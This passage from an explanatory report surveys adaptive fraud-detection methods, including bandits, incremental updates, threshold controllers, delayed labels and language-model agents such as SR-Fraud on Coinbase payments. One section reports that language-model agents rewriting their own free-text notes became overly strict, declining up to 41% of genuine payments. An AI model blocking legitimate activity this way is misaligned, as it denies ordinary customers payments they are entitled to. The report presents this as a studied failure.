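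2. The system keeps a set of prediction models, for example 100. For each investigation, it picks one model at random and uses it to predict the reward for a payment from each group.
3. An investigator checks the payment with the highest prediction.
4. Each model has a 50% chance of learning from the answer.

Because the models learn from different samples, they come to rank payments differently. The system may still check a payment that most of them rank low if it happens to pick a model that ranks it high.

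Soemers and colleagues tested the method on the two days of European card payments, with one investigation every 800 seconds. They also used a simulator that replaced each fraudster whose card was caught but let the others continue, so the fraudsters who were best at avoiding detection survived. These are the shares of investigated payments that were fraudulent:

| Method | Real payments | All simulated payments | Fraudsters that had adapted to XGBoost |
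|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, never updated | 37.6% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Random forest, never updated | 45.5% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Bandit | 66.9% | 39.1% | 23.8% |
| Bandit that also learns from unlabelled payments | 72.4% | 38.1% | 27.0% |

The bandits did much better than XGBoost and the random forest, but they were also the only models that kept learning, with an update after every investigation. Those updates alone could explain the lead. A comparison with a bandit that always chose the payment with the highest average prediction would have shown how much exploration added. Every version in Carcillo and colleagues' experiment retrained daily, and exploration did not improve precision.

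Active learning also depends on experts labelling examples quickly. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* that experts may respond too slowly, and that the examples they label may be out of date if the data have changed in the meantime.

Neither experiment covers declined payments, because investigators checked payments that had already gone through. To get labels for declined payments, a bank could approve a random 1% of those it would normally decline. With the detector from the earlier example and a million payments a day, this would let through about 44 payments a day, 14 of them fraudulent. At an average of $100 per fraud, the bank would lose about $42,000 a month and get around 420 fraud labels. The inverse-propensity weighting described earlier would count each of these payments 100 times in training.

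### Learning from each day's labels

Small updates can keep a fraud model current as well as full retraining does. Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection*, tested this on 50 million online card payments from Worldline. All versions used the same kind of neural network. They started with 61 days of payments, received labels after seven days, and were tested on 70 later days:

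| Updates | Average PR-AUC | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.71% | – |
| Full retraining every 30 days | 6.53% | 91 seconds |
| Full retraining every day | 10.03% | 95 seconds |
| Incremental update every 30 days | 9.70% | 42 seconds |
| Incremental update every day | 10.20% | 0.5 seconds |

Dasari's simulations also favoured incremental updates, but their labels arrived immediately. Here, incremental updates matched daily retraining even though labels arrived a week late. It is less clear why monthly incremental updates did so much better than monthly retraining. One possible reason is that the incremental network had learned from more payments in total, since each retrained network saw only the latest two months.

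PR-AUC varied more from day to day with daily incremental updates (a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points) than with no updates (2.2 points). Lebichot and colleagues attribute the day-to-day variation to the daily fraud rate, which ranged from 0.095% to 0.335%.

### Remembering old fraud

A neural network that learns only from new payments can lose its ability to recognise older fraud, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is a particular risk with types of fraud that return after a long break, such as those that recur every Christmas.

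In their 2024 study, Lebichot and colleagues measured forgetting on the same 50 million payments. They recorded a network's precision on a given day's payments just after it had learned their labels, then tested it on the same payments after further updates:

forgetting = (precision just after learning − precision later) / precision just after learning

If precision on one day's payments falls from 30% to 24%, for example, forgetting is 20%. They compared several ways to prevent this:

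| Method | What happens in each daily update | Precision among the 100 riskiest cards | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain incremental updates | The network learns only from new payments | 23.0% | High |
| Replay | It also learns from stored old payments | 23.4% | Low |
| Generated replay | It also learns from artificial old payments | 24.0% | Low |
| Parameter averaging | New parameters are averaged with all earlier ones | 23.2% | Lowest |
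| Elastic weight consolidation | Changes to important parameters carry a penalty | 24.2% | Highest |
| Partly frozen network | Only the last layer changes | 25.0% | Fairly low |
| Ten partly frozen networks | Only the last layer of each changes | 25.4% | Fairly low |
| Ten networks trained to differ | All ten learn, with a penalty for similar errors | 26.2% | Fairly high |

Worldline's experts preferred the ten partly frozen networks, which lost less than one percentage point of precision and retained earlier learning much better. Lebichot and colleagues found that a single day's payments could skew the plain incremental network for a long time. In a partly frozen network, the early layers stay fixed and later updates can correct the last layer more quickly.

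Elastic weight consolidation surprisingly came last, even though it is designed to prevent forgetting. The researchers explain that they tuned all the methods for precision, which in this case made the network adapt quickly but retain less of what it had learned.

Replay is simple, but Lebichot and colleagues rule it out for real use because of the legal limits on storing payments. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* adds that a model can overfit to the few old examples it replays. Generated replay avoids storing old payments by training a second network to produce artificial ones that resemble them. Some other methods reserve part of the network for each task, but they need to know which task an example belongs to, and a bank can't tell in advance which type of fraud a payment might be.

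The 70-day test was too short to include a yearly pattern such as Christmas shopping. It also measured memory on payments the network had already trained on, so some of what the network forgot may have been details of individual payments that would not help it catch the same kind of fraud again.

### Keeping the network able to learn

A network can also have the opposite problem, where long training on changing data may gradually reduce its plasticity, or ability to learn from new data. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests for this by giving a network that has already trained for a long time a fixed amount of training on new data and measuring how much it improves.

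*FIRE* (2026) lists possible warning signs, including neurons that become inactive and parameters that keep growing. Remedies include resetting the network partway towards an earlier state and penalising parameters that move too far from their starting values. A reset may erase what the network has learned about old fraud, so a bank would have to test for this loss as well as the warning signs.

It is unclear how serious loss of plasticity is for payments. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most experiments switch abruptly from one task to another, and finds that the loss is less of an issue when the data change gradually. Much of the change in payments is gradual. In the 2021 Worldline test, the network updated incrementally each day did as well as one trained from scratch every day, so it showed no obvious loss of plasticity over 70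 days. Dasari's good results with incremental updates are weak evidence on this problem because they came from a linear classifier.

In streaming reinforcement learning, an agent uses each experience for one update and then discards it, so it needs no replay memory. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) explains that such agents need a great deal of experience, and that training can become unstable because successive experiences are so similar. A fraud agent that learns this way would have the same problem during an attack, when many similar payments arrive together.

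Researchers have made progress on this instability. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) credits a 2024 study by Elsayed and colleagues with large improvements from better optimizers, starting parameters and normalization (keeping the values inside the network on a similar scale). Nilaksh and colleagues also trained their agent to predict its own future internal representations, and adjusted its updates to interfere less with each other. Their agent outperformed earlier streaming agents on three sets of video games. But some robot tasks, such as walking on four legs, are still hard to learn this way from scratch, according to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026).

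None of these methods solves the problem of late labels, because games give rewards almost immediately. Elsayed and colleagues' agents used eligibility traces, which let a reward change the value of earlier decisions but fade with every step. With the Mastercard agent's discount factor of 0.99, a trace would fall below 0.005% of its original strength after 1,000 payments, or less than 90 seconds at a million payments a day. A bank would instead have to store each payment until its label arrived and update the model then, so it would still need a large memory.

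### Adjusting the threshold continuously

Every update can change a model's scores, so a threshold that worked before an update may block too many payments after it. A simple controller can correct this by adjusting the threshold after each payment.

The idea comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), which introduced a method for adjusting prediction ranges meant to contain the true value, for example, 90% of the time. The method widens the next range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. On stock prices, the success rate stayed close to 90% even through the 2008 financial crisis, when a version without these adjustments failed badly for some stocks.

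Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a version that acts directly on an alarm threshold. For a bank that wants to control its block rate, the rule is:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (b − target block rate)

Here b is 1 if the system blocked the latest payment and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. With a target of 0.5% and η = 0.01, each blocked payment raises the threshold by 0.00995 and each approved payment lowers it by 0.00005. It takes 199 approvals to cancel one block, so the threshold settles where the system blocks one payment in 200.

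For any sequence of T payments, the average block rate differs from the target by at most R / (η × T), where R is the width of the threshold's range. With scores between 0 and 1, the difference after a million payments is at most about 0.01 percentage points.

The guarantee covers only the average. A system that blocked nothing one week and 1% of payments the next would also average 0.5%. Gibbs and Candès point out that a larger step size lets the method adapt faster but makes it more volatile.

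A controller can also hide a problem. If every score suddenly rose by 0.1, the controller would raise the threshold by the same amount after about ten extra blocks, and the block rate would return to normal. If the scores rose that much evenly over a day, the ten extra blocks would be spread among roughly 5,000 ordinary ones. A bank that monitored only its block rate would notice nothing, so it also has to monitor how far the threshold has moved.

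### Controlling errors that come to light late

The bank knows its block rate immediately, but customers care about the share of legitimate payments declined, and fraud losses depend on the missed-fraud rate. Controlling either rate requires labels, and *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that delay can make a controller overshoot.

For example, suppose the missed-fraud rate jumps to 40% from its target of 30%, and labels take four weeks to arrive. Every week, the bank adjusts its threshold to remove half of the excess in the latest labels, which is five percentage points. Two adjustments would bring the rate back to 30%, but the next three sets of labels still come from payments made before the first adjustment took effect, so the bank makes three more adjustments of the same size. The four adjustments lower the missed-fraud rate to 20%, and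 the bank declines many more genuine customers than it intended.

Smaller steps reduce the overshoot but also slow the response to a real attack. When one day's labels arrive on different days, *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* instead scales each adjustment by the share of labels that have arrived, so that a full day's labels produce one full step.

Labels that never arrive need a different correction. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives more weight to feedback that was unlikely to arrive, much like the weighting of randomly checked payments described earlier.

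Late labels also weaken the mathematical guarantees. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), some of the error terms grow in proportion to the longest delay allowed, and the method discards any label that arrives later. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), the guarantee for a monitoring method holds with late labels only if the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. Payments don't meet this condition, because labels for fraudulent and genuine payments arrive at different times.

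### What a fixed block rate costs during an attack

No controller can keep every error rate steady when the amount of fraud changes. If a bank caps its block rate at 0.5%, it can block at most 500 of every 100,000 payments. If fraud then jumps to 1% of payments, there are 1,000 frauds, and even a perfect detector has to let half of them through. In general, when fraud is more common than the cap allows:

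missed-fraud rate ≥ 1 − (maximum block rate / prevalence)

A real detector would miss more than half, because some of its 500 blocks would be genuine payments. These are the results for the detector from the earlier example, assuming that 80% of its blocks are fraudulent once the cap forces it to be stricter:

| Per 100,000 payments | Before the attack | During the attack, same threshold | During the attack, block rate capped at 0.5% |
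|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds attempted | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds missed | 60 | 300 | 600 |
| Genuine payments declined | 299 | 297 | 100 |
| Block rate | 0.44% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

With the cap, missed frauds grow tenfold although attempted fraud grows only fivefold. Genuine customers have fewer payments declined than before, so neither their complaints nor the block rate would reveal the attack. With the old threshold, the decline rate for genuine payments stays at 0.3%, but investigators who review blocked payments have more than twice as much work.

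A bank must therefore decide in advance which rate may change during an attack. It could let the controller correct small shifts and require a person to approve any larger change to the threshold.

### Which requirements have been tested together?

Experiments on real payments have combined some of these requirements:

| Study | Late labels | Active choice of investigations | Updates | Protection against forgetting |
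|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcillo and colleagues, test by card | Yes | Yes | Daily | No |
| Soemers and colleagues | No | Yes | After each investigation | No |
| Lebichot and colleagues, 2021 | 7 days | No | Daily | No |
| Lebichot and colleagues, 2024 | 7 days | No | Daily | Yes |

The 2024 Worldline study comes closest to realistic continuous learning because it combines daily updates, late labels and protection against forgetting. But in all four studies, the model only ranked payments for investigators, who checked a fixed number. The models did not decline payments, so their decisions could not hide labels and they did not need to control a decline rate. eBay's newer agent learned from blocked payments, but Qu and colleagues did not update it during their test.

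### Checking an update before it goes live

A faulty update made in half a second can affect thousands of customers before anyone notices. A bank can first run the updated model in shadow mode, where it scores live payments while the old model still makes the decisions. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud detection when AI agents make purchases, includes a payment guard that can similarly be set to observe or enforce.

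A shadow run can show within a day how the update would change the block rate and which customers it would newly decline. The bank should include the whole system in the shadow run, because errors from separate parts add up. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, seven detectors that each flagged 10% of legitimate activity together sent 47% of it to review.

A shadow run can't quickly show whether the new decisions are better. If labels take 30 days and the model updates daily, the bank will make 30 more updates before it can judge the first. Some labels will never arrive, because the old model still declines payments that the new one would approve. Fraudsters are also still responding to the old model.

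The bank can test each update immediately on a fixed set of older frauds, including types that have not appeared recently. It can also reject any update that changes too many decisions on the previous day's payments. To find out how well the model adapts to new fraud, the bank has to test the whole update procedure, for example by replaying several months of payments and releasing each label only on the day it originally arrived.

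If a faulty update still gets through, the bank needs to roll back to an earlier version, so it has to save each model together with its threshold. It should also remove the data that caused the fault, or the next update may repeat it. None of the four payment studies tested a rollback, but it could correct faults like those in Worldline's network, where data from single days worsened predictions for a long time.

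## Do language-model agents adapt to new fraud more reliably?

A language-model agent can notice that a payment looks odd next to the customer's recent ones, even without examples of the new fraud. It can also receive new rules or notes once labels arrive. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested both abilities in *SR-Fraud*, on payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Their agent caught far more of one sudden attack than conventional classifiers did, but over the whole test it was not clearly better than a classifier retrained every month.

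### How SR-Fraud decides

A conventional classifier and hand-written rules screen all payments first, and SR-Fraud is meant to examine only the risky or ambiguous ones. A language model reads a description of the payment, up to 15 of the customer's latest payments, and a summary of how quickly they followed one another. It outputs a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks payments at levels 4 and 5.

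The language model is frozen, and the system adapts through a separate list of rules, which can change only borderline decisions. An escalation rule blocks matching payments at level 3, and a release rule approves matching payments at level 4. No rule can affect a payment at level 1, 2 or 5.

Once a week, a second language-model agent studies a summary of missed fraud and of borderline payments that went through. It suggests conditions that might separate fraud from genuine payments, such as amounts above a certain limit. An ordinary program combines these conditions into thousands of candidate rules, tests them against past labels and selects which to adopt.

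### The label wall and the Wilson bounds

To imitate label delay, the researchers hid each week's outcomes for two weeks. A fraud committed in week 8, for example, could not influence the rules before week 10.

The program also has to avoid rules that looked good by luck. For each escalation rule, it counts the additional payments n that the rule would have blocked and the share p of them that were fraudulent. It then calculates a cautious estimate of that share, called the Wilson lower bound:

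lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Tan and colleagues set z to 1, which corresponds to about 84% confidence. The lower bound must exceed 1.15 times the precision of the agent's existing blocks.

If 30% of the payments the agent blocks are fraudulent, the lower bound on a new rule's precision must be above 34.5%. A candidate rule would have blocked ten more payments, four of them fraudulent. Its precision is 40%, but the lower bound is 26%, so the program rejects it. With 40 frauds among 100 payments, the precision is the same but the lower bound is 35.2%, so the rule passes.

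A candidate whose true precision is exactly at the limit would pass this test about one time in six, and the program tests thousands of candidates. Other requirements reduce the risk, such as evidence from at least two different weeks and a maximum of five new rules a week. In the main experiment, the program made 9,789 checks, added eight rules to the initial five and later removed two. Raising z to 2.58 reduced the system's lead over an unchanged classifier from 8.0 to 6.8 points of F1, so the results do not depend heavily on the lenient setting.

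Release rules are harder to test because of selective labels. The program uses approved level-3 payments as a stand-in for blocked ones. It adopts a release rule only if a cautious upper estimate of the fraud rate among released payments is below the agent's usual precision.

### Results over nine weeks

The researchers replayed 16,140 payments from nine weeks, 813 of them fraudulent. Coinbase had approved them all, so labels exist even for those that SR-Fraud would have blocked. The main comparison was with CatBoost, which, like XGBoost, builds boosted decision trees. One CatBoost model never changed, and another was retrained monthly with the same two-week delay in receiving labels. Both had thresholds that blocked 5% of the test payments.

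Tan and colleagues publish most results only as differences from the unchanged CatBoost model. Combined with the block rates, these differences give approximate totals. The language model here is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| System | Block rate | Frauds caught | Genuine payments declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, unchanged | 5.00% | 260 | 550 |
| CatBoost, retrained monthly | 5.00% | 290 | 520 |
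| Language model without rules | 5.97% | 300 | 670 |
| SR-Fraud (language model with rules) | 6.08% | 360 | 620 |

The rules helped the language model catch about 60 more frauds while declining about 40 fewer genuine payments. They also helped it catch larger frauds. Its dollar-weighted recall, the share of the stolen money it stopped, rose from 7.6 percentage points below that of the unchanged CatBoost model to 11.7 points above.

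These are SR-Fraud's leads in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Over the language model without rules | Over monthly CatBoost blocking 5% | Over monthly CatBoost blocking as many payments as SR-Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 5.4 (2.8 to 8.1) | 0.3 (−4.7 to 5.1) | 3.1 (−1.8 to 7.6) |
| Recall | 7.3 (4.0 to 10.7) | 8.1 (1.7 to 14.4) | 3.7 (−2.8 to 10.4) |
| F1 | 6.2 (3.6 to 9.0) | 3.8 (−1.5 to 8.8) | 3.3 (−1.8 to 8.4) |
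| Dollar-weighted recall | 19.3 (14.3 to 24.5) | 7.8 (0.6 to 15.2) | 1.9 (−5.4 to 9.1) |

The last column is the fairest comparison with CatBoost, since a system that blocks more payments usually catches more fraud. All four intervals in that column include zero, so SR-Fraud's lead over the retrained classifier could be due to chance. Its leads over the unchanged classifier in precision, recall and F1 remained statistically significant when both blocked the same number of payments.

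Most of the benefit from SR-Fraud's rules came from the five it started with, which it had derived from earlier months. Updating the rules weekly during the test added only 0.4 points of F1 and 4.3 points of dollar-weighted recall over keeping the initial rules throughout. The updates helped more with two other language models, adding 2.4 and 1.7 points of F1. Labels took two weeks to arrive and the test lasted nine weeks, so new rules had little time to prove useful.

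### The attack in week 8

In week 8, a coordinated attack produced 206 low-value frauds, a quarter of all the fraud in the test. Compared with the unchanged CatBoost model, the monthly retrained model caught about 19 more of them, the language model without rules about 79 more, and the language model with rules about 86 more.

The labels from this attack would have become available only after the replay ended, so no rule could have been based on them. The language model recognised the attack from the customers' recent payments. The rules were more useful against other fraud, since only about seven of the 60 additional frauds they caught belonged to the attack.

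An experiment with swapped histories confirms that the agent relies on the customer's own behaviour. Among customers with at least three earlier payments, the language model blocked 4.5% of payments when it was given the correct history and 60.6% when it was given another customer's. A fault that attached the wrong records to payments could therefore cause the agent to block most of them.

The attack also accounts for all of SR-Fraud's lead over the retrained classifier. When both blocked the same number of payments, SR-Fraud caught about 30 more frauds over the nine weeks: about 50 more in the attack and about 20 fewer of the other 607. If week 8 had been an ordinary week, the retrained classifier might have caught more frauds than SR-Fraud.

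It is also unclear whether catching the attack required a language model. The researchers trained a conventional neural network on sequences of up to ten earlier payments, and its overall F1 was 1.4 points higher than the unchanged CatBoost model's. They do not report how well it detected the attack.

### Why free-text notes raised the block rate

Tan and colleagues also tested a simpler way to learn from mistakes, adapted from a 2023 method called Reflexion. Each week, the language model studied the same kind of evidence behind the same label wall. Instead of proposing rules for a program to test, it rewrote a page of notes, which went straight into its instructions for the following week. The block rates were:

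| Language model | Without notes or rules | With free-text notes | With verified rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.97% | 14.80% | 6.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.10% | 32.24% | 4.59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.60% | 41.44% | 6.44% |

The notes helped the agents catch more fraud but also led them to decline more genuine payments than any bank could accept. With GPT-5.4, the agent caught about 57% of the fraud and declined about 41% of genuine payments.

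The notes had no safeguard against overgeneralising. If several missed frauds were large purchases from new accounts, the model could write that such purchases are suspicious without counting how many honest customers make them. Selective labels probably made this worse. The evidence included missed frauds but not the outcomes of blocked payments, so most of it supported stricter judgements.

The experiment doesn't prove that verification alone made the difference, because the notes could change any decision while the verified rules could change only borderline ones. The researchers also deliberately did not ask the model to check its conclusions, so more careful notes might have done less damage.

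Some of the failure also came from the coarse five-level scale. When the researchers blocked only payments rated level 5, the block rate with notes fell to 4.34% for Sonnet and 3.79% for Opus, but was still 12.06% for GPT-5.4. At this stricter threshold, Sonnet's F1 equalled that of the monthly retrained CatBoost model. The notes had shifted Sonnet's scores so far that the original threshold no longer worked, but Sonnet could still rank payments.

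The researchers chose CatBoost's thresholds to produce a rate of exactly 5%, so that figure is not evidence of greater stability. The verified system's rates of 4.6% to 6.4% resulted from its own decisions, but they are averages over nine weeks, and Tan and colleagues do not report how much the block rate or decline rate changed from week to week.

### From the replay to live payments

The replay covered one private stream of payments. Coinbase kept every fraudulent payment but only a sample of the genuine ones, which made fraud more common than in real traffic. If fraud made up 0.6% of payments, as in the training data, SR-Fraud's recall and decline rate would give a precision of about 6% instead of 36%.

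The agent's decisions also did not alter what happened next. A fraudulent payment that SR-Fraud would have blocked still appeared in the customer's later history, and fraudsters could not react to the new system. Language models can give different answers to the same question, but each main setup had only one full replay because of the cost, so the confidence intervals do not include this variation. The two-week label delay is also short. With a 120-day delay, no labels would have arrived before the replay ended.

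SR-Fraud took 1.45 seconds per payment on average, while CatBoost took less than 0.1 seconds. SR-Fraud is too slow for the online checkouts that Mao and colleagues describe. Each call to Sonnet also costs about 1.8 cents, or $18,000 a day for a million daily payments, which is another reason to send Sonnet only selected payments.

A newer language model can make the system worse. Without rules, F1 was 16.8 points lower with Sonnet 5 than with Sonnet 4.6, 5.5 points lower with Opus 5 than with Opus 4.5, and 6.1 points lower with GPT-5.6 than with GPT-5.4. A bank that relies on an outside provider would have to repeat its tests before each model change. The researchers also trained a small open model, which they could run themselves, on fraud labels. It performed about as well as SR-Fraud and answered 90% of requests within 0.94 seconds, but it would need retraining to learn about new fraud.

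### Other tests of language models on later payments

eBay, which also used language models to write rewards for its reinforcement-learning agent, has tested rules written by language models for a longer period. In *Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three language models read a summary of a frozen classifier and proposed rules for fraud it might miss. The researchers used labels from February 2026 to select the rules and calculate how much each should raise or lower a payment's score. They then left everything unchanged and replayed payments from March to September.

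At equal recall, the classifier with rules had higher precision than the classifier alone in all seven months. The monthly lead ranged from 2.4 to 8.8 percentage points, though the intervals for May and June included zero. Over the whole period, the lead averaged 5.6 points (95% interval 4.3 to 7.1). The test payments came from a control group that eBay approves regardless of score, which avoids the problem of selective labels. The rules helped only at the strictest thresholds and made results slightly worse at looser ones. eBay has not used the system on live payments.

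In a separate experiment, Qu and colleagues compared the rules with retraining a classifier whose training data contained only approved payments. Full retraining reduced precision at equal recall by 41.7 points, while the rules raised it by 1.6. The researchers explain that the new training data had the same bias as the old. They did not try weighting the data to correct the bias, so the experiment does not show that rules generally beat retraining.

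The proposed rules were useful only with careful weighting. When the system simply counted how many rules a payment matched, recall at equal precision fell by 25 points. Results also depended on the language model. Rules from one model alone raised recall by 3.9 points, while those from another lowered it by 0.3. The models ranked differently on a public dataset.

*SHERLOCK*, the system at the online retailer JD.com, drafts analyses of suspicious cases for expert reviewers. During 90 days of use, the share of analyses that reviewers accepted fell twice and recovered each time after the system was retrained on their corrections. The share settled at 86% after the first update and peaked at 87% after the second. These recoveries are evidence that the system adapted in live use, but the acceptance rate measures agreement with reviewers rather than how much fraud the system caught.

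Other studies report good results without testing later periods. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, gave language models similar past payments with their labels. On the IEEE-CIS payments, this raised one model's F1 from 0.04 to 0.62, but specialised classifiers still did better overall. In *SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents write and improve the code for a fraud classifier. Both studies chose their test payments at random, so their results provide little evidence about how well these methods detect new fraud.

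### Pretrained payment models

A pretrained payment model learns from payment histories much as a language model learns from text. In *PRAGMA*, for example, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) hid parts of customers' records at the bank Revolut and trained a neural network to fill them in. This step needs no fraud labels. Developers can then adapt the model to fraud detection with a smaller set of labelled payments.

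The strongest evidence comes from a live test at the payment company Ant International. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned payments to their pretrained model, an older neural network, or an XGBoost model that the company periodically retrained. From June 8 to August 2, the models scored payments without blocking any. The 0.5% of payments that the pretrained model scored as riskiest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% for XGBoost.

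From August 3 to October 14, each model made real decisions and could intervene in 0.5% of payments. The chargeback rate was 28% lower with the pretrained model than with XGBoost. Unlike the Coinbase replay, this test measured actual losses, and fraudsters could respond to the models' decisions. But a thief blocked by one model could try again and reach another, which may have exaggerated the difference. Han and colleagues do not report results for separate months or say how often they updated the pretrained model, so the test does not show how steady its performance was.

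Pretraining may also help when labels are scarce, as they are just after a new fraud appears. In a test on payments from Hong Kong, a pretrained model trained on a tenth of the available labels found 27.8% of the fraud in the 0.5% of payments it rated riskiest. The same network without pretraining found 10.4% with all the labels. The test involved a new market rather than a new type of fraud, so the benefit might differ against a new attack.

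Other companies have published less. Stripe announced in 2025 that its pretrained model had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%, but did not describe the test. In these attacks, thieves try many stolen cards to find out which still work. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a Visa model trained on 24 months of payments and tested on a single later month, too short a period to show how its performance changes over time.

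Because each company uses private data, nobody can compare these models directly. *INTENT* (Kvist, Lidman Hillbom and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public test built from shopping and video data, in which models predict a customer's next choice instead of fraud. A neural network's score on familiar items fell by 25% to 68% when it was tested on a later period. On three of the five datasets, even the score of a fixed rule that always predicted the customer's previous choice fell by 21% to 64%, so much of the loss came from changes in customers' behaviour.
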